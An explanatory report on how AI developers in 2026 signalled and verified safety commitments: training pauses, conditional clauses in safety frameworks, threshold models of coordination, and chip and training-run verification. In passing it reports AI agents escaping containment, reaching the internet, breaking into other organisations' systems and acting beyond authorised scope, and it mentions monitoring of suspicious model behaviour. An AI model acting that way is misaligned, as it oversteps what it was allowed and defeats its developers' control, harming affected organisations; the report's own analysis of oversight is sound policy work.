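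A developer's staff could hold it to its commitments if many of them would leave when it broke one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a milder form of this pressure. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz worries that candidates who want to fit in may exaggerate how much such practices matter to them.

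In his first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a more capable group of agents might do. He proposed that developers admit outside evaluators, that developers in democratic countries coordinate on standards and speed, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the first step. Amodei presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

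Six weeks later Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock-market listing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets it to mean that the company would not limit its pace unless the whole industry did, and that it told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI. A sincere developer in an assurance game would say this because it does not want to be careful alone, but an exploiter would also say it to justify continuing to race.

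Musk replied to the essay after about an hour, writing "Dario is right", and Altman agreed at 12:30. Hassabis wrote at seven in the evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work, as Berkowitz reported. Musk's reply was the most surprising because he had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. He later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could choose not to release what they developed, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. An exploiter could easily accept that kind of slowdown, since it could keep using its strongest models to build the next ones.

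Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. His answer is some evidence that a company head could decline to join in, which makes the other three heads' endorsements slightly more informative. But declining may have been easier by then, because President Trump had rejected a slowdown.

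David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, in effect asked for a costly signal when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour.

Altman could point to one decision that appeared costly. He told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. This may have delayed a large inflow of money. But according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, OpenAI also wanted to wait until 2027 to see how investors received Anthropic's listing. Fortune published the interview on the day Amodei's essay appeared, but Altman had given it the day before, so his decision was not a response to the essay.

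### Pauses after accidents

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026. In August, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the pause covered training aimed at deployment and lasted two weeks, and OpenAI held back its largest planned run until 28 August. AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September, so the pause cannot have delayed its leading product for long.

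In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and had paused, for several weeks, its riskier training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks). Anthropic chose which environments counted as risky, and outsiders could not see whether they were running. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

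OpenAI's second pause was broader. In September one of its research models used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but it gave no figure. It also complained that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers kept to comparable standards.

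Those other developers also had little information about OpenAI. It announced on 23 October that training had resumed 22 days earlier, a delay twice as long as the pause itself. A rival that had slowed down in response to the pause would have held back for three weeks while OpenAI was training again.

Outsiders can check the results of OpenAI's training pause more easily than the pause itself. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the word "fakeability" for how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it stands for. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their closed environments, and they found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers released corrected versions and published a record of the flaw, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*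 (2026). OpenAI could hardly have faked this, so it did do some security work, but it could have done the same work without pausing training. METR and Redwood Research, which had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, said they had not verified that OpenAI had fixed them.

None of these pauses separates the two types well, because an exploiter would probably also stop after an accident of this kind. A model that breaks out can damage its developer's own systems, and one that breaks into other people's computers exposes the developer to lawsuits. A large legal claim costs much more than a two-week pause. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, and Anthropic's models had also broken into other companies' systems during tests.

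The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra raises a similar problem. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Rivals could see that the model did not appear, and OpenAI lost whatever it would have earned from it. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, since customers do not want a model that does things they have not authorised, and they might sue over the consequences. The gap was also short, as GPT-6.2 Astra was available in November, and Mowshowitz's complaint about mission creep in that model suggests a related fault.

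OpenAI could also have kept using GPT-6.1 internally to develop its next model. That would look the same from outside as holding the model back for safety.

The same doubt applies to the act of restraint that may have set Anthropic back the most. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, quotes Amodei as writing in October that the company had held back Claude Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Losing a lead is the right kind of sacrifice, but holding back a release lets rivals catch up in sales, and it slows the developer's own research only if the developer also limits its internal use of the model.

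### Anthropic's delay before any accident

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said that no incident had caused the delay. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer with a three-month lead would lose half of it in a six-week delay.

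The delay may well be expensive for Anthropic. More than 80% of its revenue in the quarter before the prospectus came from models less than six months old, so a late model means lost sales. The company must also keep paying for rented chips and servers. It has moved dozens of engineers from improving models to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). This sets back an exploiter more than a sincere developer, because an exploiter needs those engineers to race.

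Several things reduce what Anthropic gives up. Smaller research projects are continuing, and Amodei acknowledged that they will make up part of the lost time. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, shortly before its shares began trading, so its current products were not late. It is using the time largely to protect its models from theft, which an exploiter would also want to do, since a stolen model would destroy its lead.

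The timing of Amodei's essay suggests other motives. He published it 11 days after Anthropic's listing on 19 November, which raised about $81 billion. The critic at Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 often came close to a product launch or a financial event, but concedes that this does not prove anyone planned it. The shares rose by about 7% on the morning the essay was published, but this is weak evidence of how costly investors thought the delay was. An index provider was adding the shares to its indexes that day, which obliged some funds to buy, and investors had known about the delay since October.

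The earlier disclosure is better evidence that the delay was real. In the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it had put off pretraining for more than a month, and it listed the effect of its safety measures on growth among the risks. American law punishes false statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic had a stronger reason to be accurate there than in an essay. The disclosure is weaker evidence of motive, because Anthropic had a legal duty to tell investors about important risks.

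Rivals also cannot measure the delay from the prospectus. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original plan, and it will be just as hard for outsiders to see when pretraining starts in January. Evaluators working inside Anthropic might be able to confirm both dates. Otherwise, rivals have to take Anthropic's word that none of the six-week delay was due to ordinary schedule slips.

Amodei used the same essay to propose a federal law, and Anthropic may hope to burden its competitors with it. A developer that has just raised $81 billion can afford government tests and embedded evaluators more easily than a smaller one trying to catch up. But the law would apply only to developers at or near the frontier. It would also make them wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and the leader has the most to lose from a delay. Support for regulation is therefore poor evidence of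 a developer's intentions.

A company's private lobbying may reveal more. According to Tech Trenches, Politico reported in October on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only when the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state rules. Two days after the full text became public, an Anthropic employee said the company would revise that part, and in November Amodei argued that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Anthropic may have responded to criticism, or it may have wanted a weaker law than it was willing to defend in public. Its next draft would help rivals judge which explanation is right.

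Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and promised to wait 14 days after training each one before using it in research to make later models more capable. The 14-day wait comes closest to what the separating condition requires, because research on safety, security and alignment is exempt. A developer that wants to do that work first loses little, while one that wants to race loses two weeks of using its best model to build a more capable one.

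The loss from waiting 14 days is probably too small to deter an exploiter. Even if a new model doubled the speed of research, a developer could make up the lost work within about a week of starting to use it. Anthropic also decides for itself which models "advance the frontier" and which research counts as safety work. The critic at Tech Trenches found nothing in the essay about who would check that Anthropic waited the full 14 days. Unless someone checks, an exploiter could announce the same wait and ignore it.

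## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

A developer that promises to be careful whatever its rivals do may fall behind without making the world much safer. Its rivals know this, so they may doubt that it will keep the promise. A conditional commitment, a promise to take or keep a safety measure depending on what rivals do, is easier to believe because the developer never has to be careful alone. But if every developer waits for the others to act first, none of them will adopt the measure.

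### Who goes first

Suppose each of three developers, A, B and C, has a threshold, which is the number of rivals that must slow down before the developer will. If the thresholds are 0, 1 and 2 respectively, A slows down without waiting for anyone, B follows when it sees A slow down, and C follows when it sees that both have.

If A's threshold is 1 instead of 0, A waits for B, B waits for A, and C waits for both. Nobody slows down, although all three would keep to a slowdown once it had started. The sociologist Mark Granovetter made the same point about riots in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his example, 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, and all of them riot. If the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, only one person riots. The absence of a slowdown is therefore weak evidence that developers would refuse one.

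Developers can solve this problem with an agreement that takes effect only when enough of them have signed. If A signs first, it can carry on as before until B signs, and then both slow down. In general, an agreement that needs k signatures can take effect if at least k developers have thresholds of k − 1 or less.

| Thresholds of A, B and C | No agreement | Two signatures needed | Three signatures needed |
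|---|---|---|---|
| **0, 1, 2** | All slow down | All slow down | All slow down |
| **1, 1, 2** | Nobody does | A and B sign, C follows | All slow down |
| **2, 2, 2** | Nobody does | Nobody does | All slow down |
| **1, 1, never** | Nobody does | A and B slow down | Nobody does |

Requiring every developer to sign before a commitment takes effect reassures the most cautious signers but gives each developer a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and several of them still have not.

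An agreement in which each developer's safety commitments depend on what its rivals do solves only the problem of starting to cooperate. A developer that planned to exploit the others would sign too, so the others still need to see what it does afterwards.

Suppose developer A will slow down regardless of what the others do, B will slow down once one other developer has, and C will slow down once two others have. If B and C cannot see that A has slowed down, neither follows. If C cannot see that B has slowed down, only C continues at full speed. Hiding C's slowdown changes nothing, because neither A nor B is waiting for it. Checks are therefore most valuable on the developers that slow down early.

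An agreement among developers with thresholds of 1, 1 and 2 is more fragile. Suppose all three have slowed down, and then A and C can no longer observe B. C sees only one rival slowing, so it speeds up. A then sees no rival slowing, so it speeds up too. B, which had kept its word, sees both rivals speeding up and does the same, so the slowdown collapses although nobody set out to cheat.

### What Anthropic has promised

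Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, it committed the company to pausing training if its models' capabilities grew faster than it could put the necessary safeguards in place. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

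That pledge always had some exceptions, which Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) traced in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI in London. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being on course to cause an imminent global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures.

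Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it declines to commit to the recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

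| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| **It has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will** | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
| **It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind** | To match or exceed their reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it can |
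| **It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which it could adopt at similar or lower cost** | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these commitments covers the case where Anthropic and a rival are equally advanced and the rival's safeguards are weak, which is when the pressure to race is likely to be greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the commitments do not cover, but it has not promised to.

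If three evenly matched developers each made only the second commitment, each would have a threshold of 2, and none would have to delay first. The first commitment could start a chain of delays, because it requires the leader to delay without waiting for anyone else. But it lapses if rivals catch up, and a delay helps them do so. Suppose Anthropic has a four-month lead and regards anything above two months as significant. If it stops and its rivals carry on, its obligation ends after two months. Even a four-month lead may be unusual, given how close together Amodei thinks the American developers are.

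Anthropic decides for itself when a model is highly capable. One test is whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is whether AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, if effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, doubling the rate would mean growth of about 81-fold, or two years' progress in one. Anthropic compares actual progress with what it would expect without much help from AI, which nobody can observe directly. It clarified in its July revision that steady progress does not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

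An outsider would need Anthropic's internal figures to check this, and might still disagree about how to interpret them. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an older threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision to go ahead. If their case relies heavily on the risks that rivals already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, must also approve it. Anthropic must also publish what it knows about competitors' models and how the comparison affected its decision.

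Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when the company has judged a model highly capable and has also removed so much from its public risk report that readers could not assess the conclusions. The Trust can ask for a review in other cases, but Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 report. A separate review, about once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right.

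Reviews can find faults in a developer's safety claims. METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, with access to unpublished material, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. But reviewers can't tell from Anthropic's evidence about its own models whether Google is training a highly capable one. Fully checking the commitments would require similar access to every relevant competitor.

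### OpenAI's clause and its Charter

Under the 2023 version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). In April 2025 it added a clause about rivals, which Williams and colleagues reproduce. Under this clause, OpenAI may lower its requirements in an area such as cyberattack if another developer develops or releases a system with a "High" or "Critical" capability in that area without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's.

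Before OpenAI lowers its safeguards in response to a rival's actions, it must "rigorously confirm" those actions and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to show this. OpenAI makes these judgements itself, although its internal Safety Advisory Group may review its safety decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

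Outsiders should therefore find out if OpenAI uses the clause, which is an advantage over a private decision. They could also test a rival's released model for dangerous abilities, but could not easily check an unreleased model or the protections around it.

In August 2026 OpenAI began rewriting the framework, according to Axios. OpenAI's own announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), did not mention the clause about rivals. OpenAI was still applying the existing framework on 1 September, when it classified Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, and it does not appear to have published a replacement by early December.

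In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The Charter says a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and it leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI has to judge whether the trigger applies, and the rival has to agree to the terms.

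Merging efforts would remove one competitor, so it could do more than a promise to match safeguards. But an outsider cannot observe a project's values or measure its chance of building AGI within two years. The condition about time might already be met if Amodei's Davos estimate of one or two years is right. OpenAI could still conclude that no rival was safety-conscious enough or far enough ahead, and competition gives it an incentive to do so.

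### Google DeepMind and Meta

In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols in its Frontier Safety Framework might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed this sentence in September 2025, according to Williams and colleagues, but kept a narrower version of the idea. The company says it may adjust the recommended security for a model if the model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. It also says that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

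Google DeepMind decides whether its model and a publicly available one are alike. Outsiders can test the public model, and if anyone can download it, they know its developer no longer protects it from theft. They cannot test an unreleased Google model in the same way, so they have to trust Google's assessment of it.

Meta's February 2025 framework defines critical risk in a way that depends on what other models can do. A model meets the definition only if a threatened catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model". If Meta and a rival released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither model would meet it, even if nobody could have caused the catastrophe before then.

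Williams and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to an argument that mining companies could make about a worker who had been in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have caused his disease. Each company could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all of them liable. A developer that recognised a danger and then weakened its safeguards because a rival had done so might be especially vulnerable to such a claim.

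### Whether conditions raise or lower standards

The case for conditional promises is clearest in the assurance game, where a developer prefers to be careful if its rival is careful and to race if its rival races. It would have reason to break an unconditional promise to be careful if its rival raced, but no reason to break a promise that applied only if its rival was careful. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains by racing even when its rival is careful, so it would have reason to break the conditional promise too. Making a promise conditional therefore makes it credible only if the developer prefers to be careful when its rival is.

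Anthropic's retreat from its earlier pledge can be seen this way. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, but that admitting this was more honest than quietly breaking them later. Still, when a developer replaces a firm pledge as the dangers it covers come closer, rivals have a reason to doubt its next pledge.

Williams and colleagues worry that clauses for lowering safeguards let the least responsible developer set the standard. Suppose one careless developer releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, and three others will weaken theirs once 1, 2 and 3 developers respectively have weak ones. All three do so in turn, just as thresholds of 0, 1 and 2 produced a slowdown. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival limits how far it can lower its safeguards, but that limit may be low. If the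 rival's safeguards rate 3 out of 10, OpenAI could drop from 8 to 4 and still keep its promise, provided it judged that the overall risk would hardly change.

That judgement is difficult because a developer has to establish what a rival's model can do, and developers struggle to do this even for their own models. It also has to assess the rival's safeguards, some of which the rival keeps secret. If it overestimates the model or underestimates the safeguards, it may lower its own standards unnecessarily. Commercial pressure encourages both mistakes. Williams and colleagues found that none of the frameworks explained how the developer would make these assessments.

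A second unsafe model can add risk even when developers have assessed their rivals correctly. The danger from deliberate misuse stays the same only if criminals know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by combining the two. The danger from accidents rises with the number of people using unsafe models. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second with the same independent chance nearly doubles the risk. Small increases also compound. If seven decisions each raise the total risk by 10%, the total almost doubles, though every developer can describe its own contribution as minor.

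Anthropic's current commitments mostly work in the other direction, obliging it to do more when its rivals do more. In August, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its expanded monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitored, and that it aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious behaviour. If Anthropic had strong evidence that this was much better than its own monitoring, and could match it at similar cost, it would have to make a significant effort to do so. A developer can therefore pressure its rivals to improve by publishing such details.

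But the direction of a condition matters less than what the commitment requires when a developer is unsure about its rivals. Suppose two developers treat 90% confidence as strong evidence, and each thinks there is a 50% chance that its rivals are careful. Under Anthropic's second commitment, a developer would have no duty to delay, because it could not show that its rivals were careful. Under OpenAI's clause, it would have to keep its safeguards, because it could not confirm that a rival lacked them. Developers usually know little about one another's internal models, so OpenAI's current wording is stricter on this point, though OpenAI could change it.

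Developers would have to guess less about each other if their commitments shared a trigger. In November, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds. It suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which Pachocki had recommended. It also suggested basing the first requirement on how well people can monitor the model. Perplexity scores would be easier to compare than judgments that a model is "highly capable", but only if all developers tested on the same text and reported their results honestly.

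### How companies kept earlier pledges

Companies have also made commitments together that do not depend on what rivals do. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as security, testing and the labelling of AI-generated material. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies' publicly disclosed behaviour against a detailed rubric covering eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%.

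The average score for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Those companies may still have protected their models, because the method could credit only what they had disclosed, and companies have good reasons to keep security arrangements secret. But secret safeguards do little to reassure a rival that is waiting to see whether others have kept their promises.

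At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and four more joined later. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Williams and colleagues counted 13 organisations that had published frameworks by October 2025, including 12 of the 20 signatories. IBM, Mistral and Samsung were among the eight signatories that had not. At least six signatories had also written comparisons with rivals into their frameworks, which weakens the promise to stop.

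*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 signatories' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They measure the quality of the written policies, not how well each company followed its own.

The common deadline seems to have helped. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first frameworks in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. With a fixed date, none of them had to wait for another to go first. But a deadline may work less well for a pause in training, which is much more expensive than publishing a document and much harder for outsiders to see.

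## Checking computing hardware and training without exposing secrets

A slowdown in training would take place inside data centres that rivals cannot enter. Letting them in would also expose the developer's methods, its data and perhaps the model itself. Researchers therefore look for checks that show whether a developer is keeping to an agreement while revealing as little else as possible. Most of their work concerns agreements between states, especially the United States and China.

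### What an inspection gives away

States spend heavily on arms races that both sides could avoid by agreeing on limits. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of secret cheating does not fully explain this, because a state can remove that fear by admitting inspectors. But an inspector who visits a military base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons also learns how to attack it.

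In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it. An agreement is worth S more to the two states together than an arms race, and up to the whole of S can go to the first state as a reward for keeping to the limits. In each period, secret arming costs k and produces a new weapon with probability λ. Having the weapon is worth G more to that state than being caught. If it has not yet succeeded, the other state notices the attempt with probability τ. Leaving aside the discount on future gains, the first state keeps its word if

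[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward that a cheater can expect to lose, either because its attempt is noticed or because it succeeds and the finished weapon becomes known at once. The right side is what it can expect to gain. Inspections have to be closer when a cheater can succeed faster. For example, with invented values of 20 for S, 50 for G and 1 for k, the other state must notice at least 31% of unfinished attempts if arming has a 20% chance of success in each period. If the chance is 30%, it must notice at least 57%.

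Inspection can also be too thorough to sustain an agreement. Suppose any inspection that catches more than half of unfinished attempts reveals so much that the watching state would rather exploit what it learned than keep the agreement. An agreement is then possible in the first case, where catching 31% is enough, but not in the second. If inspections revealed only whether the other side was arming, the two states in the model could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

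Iraq obstructed international inspectors in the 1990s, although it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to Iraq's fear that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured the rest of the world, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count, but did not limit armies or air forces, because checking those limits would have required inspectors.

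Some states nevertheless accept close inspection. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval at home, such as a change of leader, can make agreements possible. States that previously relied on informal understandings then tend to choose light monitoring, while those that expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification.

How much an inspection reveals depends on which other secrets are kept in the same place. In AI development, the code and data that would prove a training run followed the rules are also what a rival would most like to copy. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments may one day guard this code and data as closely as the location of their nuclear weapons.

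### Four claims and six layers

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, start with a declaration. A developer states which large clusters of AI chips it owns and what it has used them for. A verifier, who could be a government or a neutral body, then has to establish four claims:

- The declared work took place as described.
- The declared work kept to the rules.
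- The known clusters did no other large-scale work.
- There are no hidden clusters.

If all four are true, no large-scale violation has taken place. Baker and colleagues define large-scale work as using thousands of advanced chips for several months, so a small experiment could escape these checks.

A violator will falsify the claim that is hardest to check. If the verifier would catch a false declaration 90% of the time but a hidden cluster only 40% of the time, a careful violator will hide a cluster and face about a 40% chance of being caught. Better checks on declarations would not raise that chance.

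Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent sets of methods, which they call layers. Each layer could in principle cover all four claims.

| Layer | What goes in | What comes out | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security features in AI chips** | Records that the chips keep and sign | Certificates showing how a model or an output came about | Some chips have such features, but probably not secure enough ones |
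| **Network taps** | A sample of the data passing between chips | Mismatches with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| **Analog sensors and reruns** | Power readings, declared code and data | Whether the declared work is real and accounts for the chips' time | Needs new sensors, tests and secure computing sites |
| **Whistleblower programmes** | Confidential reports from staff | Specific allegations | Could start with little preparation |
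| **Interviews** | Answers from staff | Admissions or inconsistencies | Could start with little preparation |
| **National intelligence** | Spying and intercepted messages | Evidence that outsiders may find hard to confirm | States already do this |

### Counting chips

The simplest method is a registry. Owners report how many AI chips they have and where, and update the record when they sell any. Inspectors visit the data centres and count a random sample, and cameras show whether anyone removes chips afterwards. Scher and Thiergart estimated, with low confidence, that governments could set up a registry and begin inspections within a year. The estimate assumes political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

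A registry of chip owners does not reveal much. Baker and colleagues consider the ownership of chips far less sensitive than their use, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

New chips are relatively easy to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors, and only ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Chips already in use are harder to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has matched only about three million, or 15% of the total, to specific buildings. Epoch AI relied on public sources and looked only for large sites, so inspectors with legal powers would presumably find more.

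Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and concluded that the search for hidden chips would fail first. As developers learn to do more with fewer chips, the verifier has to look for smaller facilities, which are harder to tell from ordinary buildings, and there are many more of them. Tracking new chips and watching known clusters remain workable for longer.

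Chips could also help prove where they are. A server at a known place sends a chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Each chip needs a secret key to prove its identity, and Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips protect their keys well enough against a determined state. In November 2024 they thought the method would take two to four years to introduce. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) still lists it among methods that nobody uses to enforce export controls, though existing technology would allow it. The paper suggests that governments could use export controls to test methods they might later need for broader agreements.

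### Rerunning part of a training run

A chip's location does not reveal what the chip is doing. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed checking this with records that developers make during training. Baker and colleagues build on his idea, as do Scher and Thiergart. The developer keeps its code, its data and copies of the model saved during training. The verifier picks some segments of the run at random. For each segment, it starts from the copy saved at the beginning, repeats the training and checks that the result approximately matches the next saved copy.

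As the developer makes these records, it can give the verifier a cryptographic fingerprint of each file instead of the file itself. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the file. It reveals practically nothing about the model, but it allows the verifier to detect if the developer later rewrites its records.

A verifier can check a training run with less computation by rerunning a random sample of its segments. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments, and the developer has lied about 50 of them. If the verifier reruns 50 segments chosen at random, it has about a 93% chance of including at least one of the false ones, and it uses 5% of the computation of the original training. This assumes that a rerun always exposes a false segment. Baker and colleagues warn that it might not, and they list better tests for false records among the open research problems.

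The rerun also needs a place where neither side can cheat the other. Baker and colleagues describe a small trusted cluster where the verifier supplies and guards the chips and the developer controls everything that leaves the site. The developer's code and data go in, and ideally only a "pass" or "fail" comes out. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order".

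Reruns confirm the work a developer has declared, but the verifier must also show that the same chips did nothing else, which it can do by adding up their time. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If verified work accounts for 6.8 million, then 400,000 are unexplained. A banned project that used 2,000 chips for two months would need about 2.9 million chip-hours, which is too many to fit into one month's gap but would fit into eight. Power meters and other sensors help confirm the total, but only roughly. A gap of the same size also matters more as developers learn to train capable models with less computing power.

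Another approach is to limit the connections between chips, which does not require anyone to see the code. Chips that train a model together must exchange very large amounts of data, whereas a chip that answers users' questions in text sends and receives little. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. Inspectors could check the cables and leave cameras behind. The two researchers consider this one of the most promising methods if an agreement is needed soon, since it mostly uses existing equipment. However, it would restrict legitimate work on images and video, and a change in how developers train models could make it less reliable.

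### Devices, certificates and proofs

AI chips could produce some of the evidence. Secure boot ensures that a chip runs only approved system software. Confidential computing processes encrypted data from several parties using a program they have all approved. With both features, a chip could sign a certificate stating which code and data had produced a model. Under a stricter design, the chip would stop working unless the verifier regularly renewed its licence.

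Early versions of confidential computing already exist. The UK AI Security Institute used some of them to run safety evaluations confidentially in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. The pilot is encouraging for cooperative testing, but verifying an agreement between rivals would also have to work when an owner wanted to deceive the verifier.

Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips could do so. Researchers have repeatedly broken leading manufacturers' security features, sometimes on small budgets, and owners usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

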